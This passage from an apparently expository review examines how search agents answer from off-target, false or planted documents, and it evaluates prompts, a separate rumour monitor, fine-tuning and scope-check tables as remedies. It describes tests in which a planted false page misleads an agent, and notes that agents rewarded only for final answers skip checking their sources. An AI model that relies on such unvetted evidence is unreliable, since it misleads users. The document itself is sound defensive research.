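With only the off-target text, the models gave the nearby answer about half as often. OLMo 2 13B raised the average because it still gave the nearby answer 62.6% of the time. For the other five models, the rate fell from 20.6% to 5.5%, a much larger improvement than Zhang and colleagues got from their instruction.

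The models did this mainly by abstaining, and three-quarters of the new abstentions replaced correct answers. They lost about three and a half correct answers for each nearby answer they avoided. They were following the instruction, since a text about 1998 is not evidence about 1997 and they were not supposed to answer from memory.

This trade-off probably makes the instruction look worse than it would be in a search agent. Wang and colleagues counted only questions that each model had answered correctly without any text, so the models had many correct answers to lose. People often use a search agent for facts the model doesn't know, such as a recent staff count, and abstaining on those questions would replace fewer correct answers.

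The losses with the correct text are harder to excuse because the instruction called for the correct answer there. Accuracy still fell by 7.4 points, and nearly all of the lost answers became wrong answers instead of abstentions. Much of the drop came from Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, which scored 77.9% and 81.3% under the new instruction, while the other four models scored between 93.0% and 99.4%. The instruction changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change lowered accuracy.

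The row for false text shows another limit. A false claim about the right year passes a check of scope, and the models were told not to correct it from memory, so answering with the false claim followed their instructions.

### Why one rate is not enough

Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the correct, misled and abstaining rates together, because neither a low rate of nearby answers nor accuracy alone can show that a remedy works. A model that always abstains never gives the nearby answer, and accuracy counts an abstention and a confident error as equally bad.

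With all the rates, a developer can decide whether a remedy is worth its cost. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1, an abstention is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs *c*. With the true off-target text alone, the average scores are

original prompt: 0.568 − 0.310*c*

stricter instruction: 0.070 − 0.152*c*

The instruction improves the score only if *c* is above about 3.1. That might hold for a question about a drug dose, but probably not for one about a film. When the correct text is also present, the instruction leads to fewer correct answers and more wrong ones, so it lowers the score whatever *c* is. A search agent doesn't know in advance which situation it is in, so the instruction's overall value depends on how often the agent finds the right document.

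### Instructions to verify before answering

An agent could also search for confirmation before it answers. *DRNOISE* tested three instructions for this on GPT-5.4, in a set-up where one false page competes with scattered truthful records. The generic instruction told the agent to make sure the retrieved documents supported its answer, and not to stop searching at the first plausible answer. The "verify" instruction said that some documents might be summaries that state an answer directly, and told the agent to check them against the underlying records. The "enforce" instruction required at least two independent records that together supported the answer.

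| Instruction | Correct with the false page present (of 100) | Switches to the false answer (of 81 tasks solved without it) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 68 |
| Generic | 28 | 56 |
| "Verify" | 67 | 16 |
| "Enforce" | 64 | 17 |

The two specific instructions reduced false answers and raised accuracy by more than 50 points, so GPT-5.4 could evidently find the correct answers when told what to look for. But whoever wrote these instructions knew that the misleading document was a summary. The paper treats them as probes of what the agent can recover, not as ready-made defences. The generic instruction better shows what a developer could achieve without knowing the threat, and it left most of the vulnerable tasks unsolved.

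All of these comparisons use the same original run without the false page, so they don't show whether the instructions would lower accuracy or lengthen searches when nothing misleading is present.

The advice that worked best in DRNoise would also do little about the Hong Kong error. The university's own 2023 staff count is a primary record, so an agent told to prefer records to summaries would favour it. The requirement for two records could also fail if the agent found 108 in both the 2023 annual report and a 2023 staff bulletin, since neither supports an answer about 2024. The generic instruction to check whether the documents support the answer comes closest to what the agent needs.

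Asking a model to reason more doesn't necessarily make it check more. When Hu and colleagues told Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek-R1 7B to reason step by step about the *Charlie Hebdo* posts, both accepted more rumours than they did without that instruction. A model can use the extra steps to justify the answer it was already likely to give.

### A separate monitor

The agent doesn't have to do the checking itself. Hu and colleagues built the Grounded Monitor, which examines a set of posts before another model judges the claim they promote. A classifier based on GPT-4.1-mini gives each post one of four labels:

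- grounds: the post would establish the claim if it were accurate
- abductive: the post makes the claim plausible without establishing it
- undermines: the post counts against the claim
- irrelevant: the post has no bearing on the claim

The monitor combines the labels into a score for how strongly the posts promote the claim. It raises an alarm if this score is at least 0.5 and no single post grounds the claim. For example, posts about delayed flights and stranded passengers might together suggest that an airport has closed, but only something like an official notice would ground that claim. The judging model still receives every post, along with a warning that none directly supports the claim.

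Hu and colleagues tested the monitor with four models on 158 rumours and 80 true claims. With the monitor, the models' decisions became more accurate by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points on the original posts, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points on new posts about fictional people and places, which made the events harder for the models to recognize.

These gains are hard to interpret because the scoring favours caution. A model scored a point on a rumour whether it called the claim false or uncertain. Since rumours made up 158 of the 238 claims, a model that answered "uncertain" every time would have scored 66.4%. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% on the fictional versions, and each scored lower on the original ones. The models could also answer "uncertain" only when the monitor was in use, so the gains combine the effects of that option and the warnings.

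When Hu and colleagues presented true claims in the same suggestive style as the rumours, the monitor found a grounding post for only 38.8% of them, so it probably warned about many true claims. Such a warning may still describe the evidence correctly, because posts can suggest a true claim without establishing it. But the combined accuracy figure doesn't show how many true claims the models stopped accepting, which a user would want to know.

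The monitor's central question suits lazy grounding better than misleading collections of posts. In the Hong Kong case, the claim would be "108 new academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024". Because the claim includes the year, the 2023 page would not establish it even if the page were entirely accurate, so a reliable classifier would not label the page as grounding.

A separate checker can also recognize scope better than the answering model. In Wang and colleagues' recognition test, Gemma 3 12B rejected 97% of the off-target texts and none of the correct ones, while OLMo 2 rejected only about half of the off-target texts.

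If Gemma screened every text and removed the ones it rejected before OLMo 2 saw them, only 3% of the off-target texts would get through. If those were as misleading as the rest, OLMo 2 would give the nearby answer on about 2% of the questions it could answer from memory (3% × 72.8%), down from 72.8%. Wang and colleagues did not test this, and real pages would probably be harder to screen than their short texts. Still, the calculation suggests that screening could help a model that ignores instructions.

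### Changes to training and search

Training could teach a model to make this check itself. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, or trained it further, on the distracting passages they had collected. They report that answer accuracy was up to 7.5% higher than after fine-tuning on conventional data for retrieval-based question answering. Both versions were fine-tuned, so the comparison measures the effect of the harder passages rather than of fine-tuning in general. The 7.5% is the best result, so a typical gain would be smaller.

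Their training set could include passages written by a language model as well as passages from search. The model-written passages help with subjects on which an ordinary search finds few misleading passages, because a model would otherwise get little practice at rejecting them.

However, the model could have become more accurate without learning to compare scopes. It might instead have learned what a typical distracting passage looks like, as Jia and Liang's retrained reading system did. A good test would be to train the model on mismatched years and places, then measure how often it gives nearby answers on another kind of mismatch, such as evidence about a person's brother instead of the person.

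Amiraz and colleagues also review some related approaches. Abdumalikov and colleagues created passages that contained the question without its answer, to teach a model when to abstain. Asai and colleagues built a system in which a model drafts an answer from a passage, then measures how faithful the draft is to the passage. This measure would not be enough to catch lazy grounding, since a draft containing only "108" is faithful to the 2023 page.

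Weller and colleagues trained a retriever that takes an instruction along with the query, so the search tool does part of the checking. Its training examples included passages that matched the query but violated the instruction. An agent could send the query "University of Hong Kong new academic staff" with the instruction that the count must be for 2024. This addresses the mismatch more directly than ordinary reranking. But the retriever would need to find the year in the text, and a strict one might exclude the 2023 report that could lead the agent to the 2024 edition.

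Zhang and colleagues propose training agents not to rely on mismatched evidence, but did not test this. One design would reward an agent for each condition it confirms with a suitable source, as well as for its final answer. An agent rewarded only for the final answer gets full credit when it reaches the right number from the wrong page, so it has less reason to check. However, the more detailed reward requires a model or person to judge whether each condition has support. If that judge misses a wrong year, training will reinforce the mistake.

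They also suggest comparing evidence with similar questions as well as the original. A checker could test whether the university's page better answers the question about 2024 or the same question about 2023. Having to choose between the two years might help models that wrongly accept some off-target texts. This would work only if the system generated the right alternative question.

### A scope check on the Hong Kong question

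These remedies all depend on comparing the conditions in the question with those in the document. For the Hong Kong question, an agent could make this comparison explicit by listing its conditions before searching, then filling in a table for each number it found.

| Condition | Question | Page | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | University of Hong Kong | University of Hong Kong | Match |
| Attribute | Number of newly appointed academic staff | Number of newly appointed academic staff | Match |
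| Year | 2024 | 2023 | Mismatch |

The agent can use the page's number as the answer only if the page matches on every row. Counting matches would be misleading, because this page meets two of the three conditions and still gives the wrong number.

The agent should copy the words from the page that establish each entry, so that it can't fill in "2024" just because the question mentions that year. Hu and colleagues similarly propose that their monitor's classifier return the relevant text with each label, so that a separate verifier can check whether the label follows from it.

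After finding the mismatch, the agent rejects 108 but keeps the page, because it shows that the university publishes this kind of count and may contain the exact name of the report or the university's term for new staff. The agent can then search for the 2024 edition by name. If it finds 123, it fills in the table again, because the new page could also have a mismatch, such as a count that includes administrative staff.

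If the agent can't find the 2024 count, it can report that 108 academics joined in 2023 and that it found no figure for 2024. A benchmark would probably mark this reply wrong, so developers have little reason to encourage it.

An agent that makes ten searches with ten results each would have to complete 100 tables to check every result. It could instead check only the documents behind its proposed answer. One table is enough to catch the Hong Kong error, as long as the agent still has time to search again. A late check of this kind worked in the clownfish case, where GPT-5 mini wrote that it had "previously got 12103", then recognized the number as a county code and changed its answer.

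### Where a scope check fails

The table is easy to complete when a page states its year clearly. Suppose the university's page instead read "108 academics joined us this year", and its only date was January 2024. "This year" could mean 2023, the academic year 2023–24 or something else. An agent will sometimes give the wrong number if it treats an unclear year as a match, and will sometimes discard the right one if it treats the year as a mismatch.

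Models have some trouble judging whether a text fits the question, even when the text's scope is clear. In the recognition test, each of the 200 off-target texts stated its scope, but Llama 3.1 8B answered "cannot determine" for 47 of them. When a search snippet leaves the year unclear, the agent should open the page. If the page is also unclear, the agent should look for another source before it decides.

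Questions with several steps need more than one table. In the fungi question, the agent had to find the database number for an order of fungi and then calculate a check digit from it. A page with the database number would not contain the check digit, so a checker that required one page to support the final answer would reject a correct result. The Grounded Monitor has this limitation because it looks for a single post that establishes the claim. It found grounding posts for 40.3% of the true claims that stated one fact, but only 25.0% of those that required interpreting the posts.

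Hu and colleagues propose extending the monitor to list the facts a conclusion depends on, link each one to its source and check the reasoning between them. For example, two altitude readings can show that a plane descended rapidly only if both are for the same plane and their times are known. For the fungi question, one check would confirm that the database number is for the order and not a family within it, and another would confirm the calculation. These checks would help only if the agent first broke the question down correctly.

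A check can also remove evidence that the agent needs. The planted record that named the game *Venture* gave Gemini 3 Flash the clue it was missing, but a filter that deleted every off-target record would have deleted this one. The agent could have kept the clue if the record had been marked as unsuitable for the final answer but available for further searches. Zhang and colleagues drew this distinction in their prompt, but a screening model that only keeps or deletes documents can't draw it.

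Keeping a page as a lead creates another risk. In the chemistry question, Tongyi DeepResearch correctly recognized 325.8 as a molecular weight, but then used it to find the wrong compound. The agent also needed to check the new compound against the question's original conditions, including its food additive status and whether it was the heaviest that qualified, because a matching molecular weight could not establish either.
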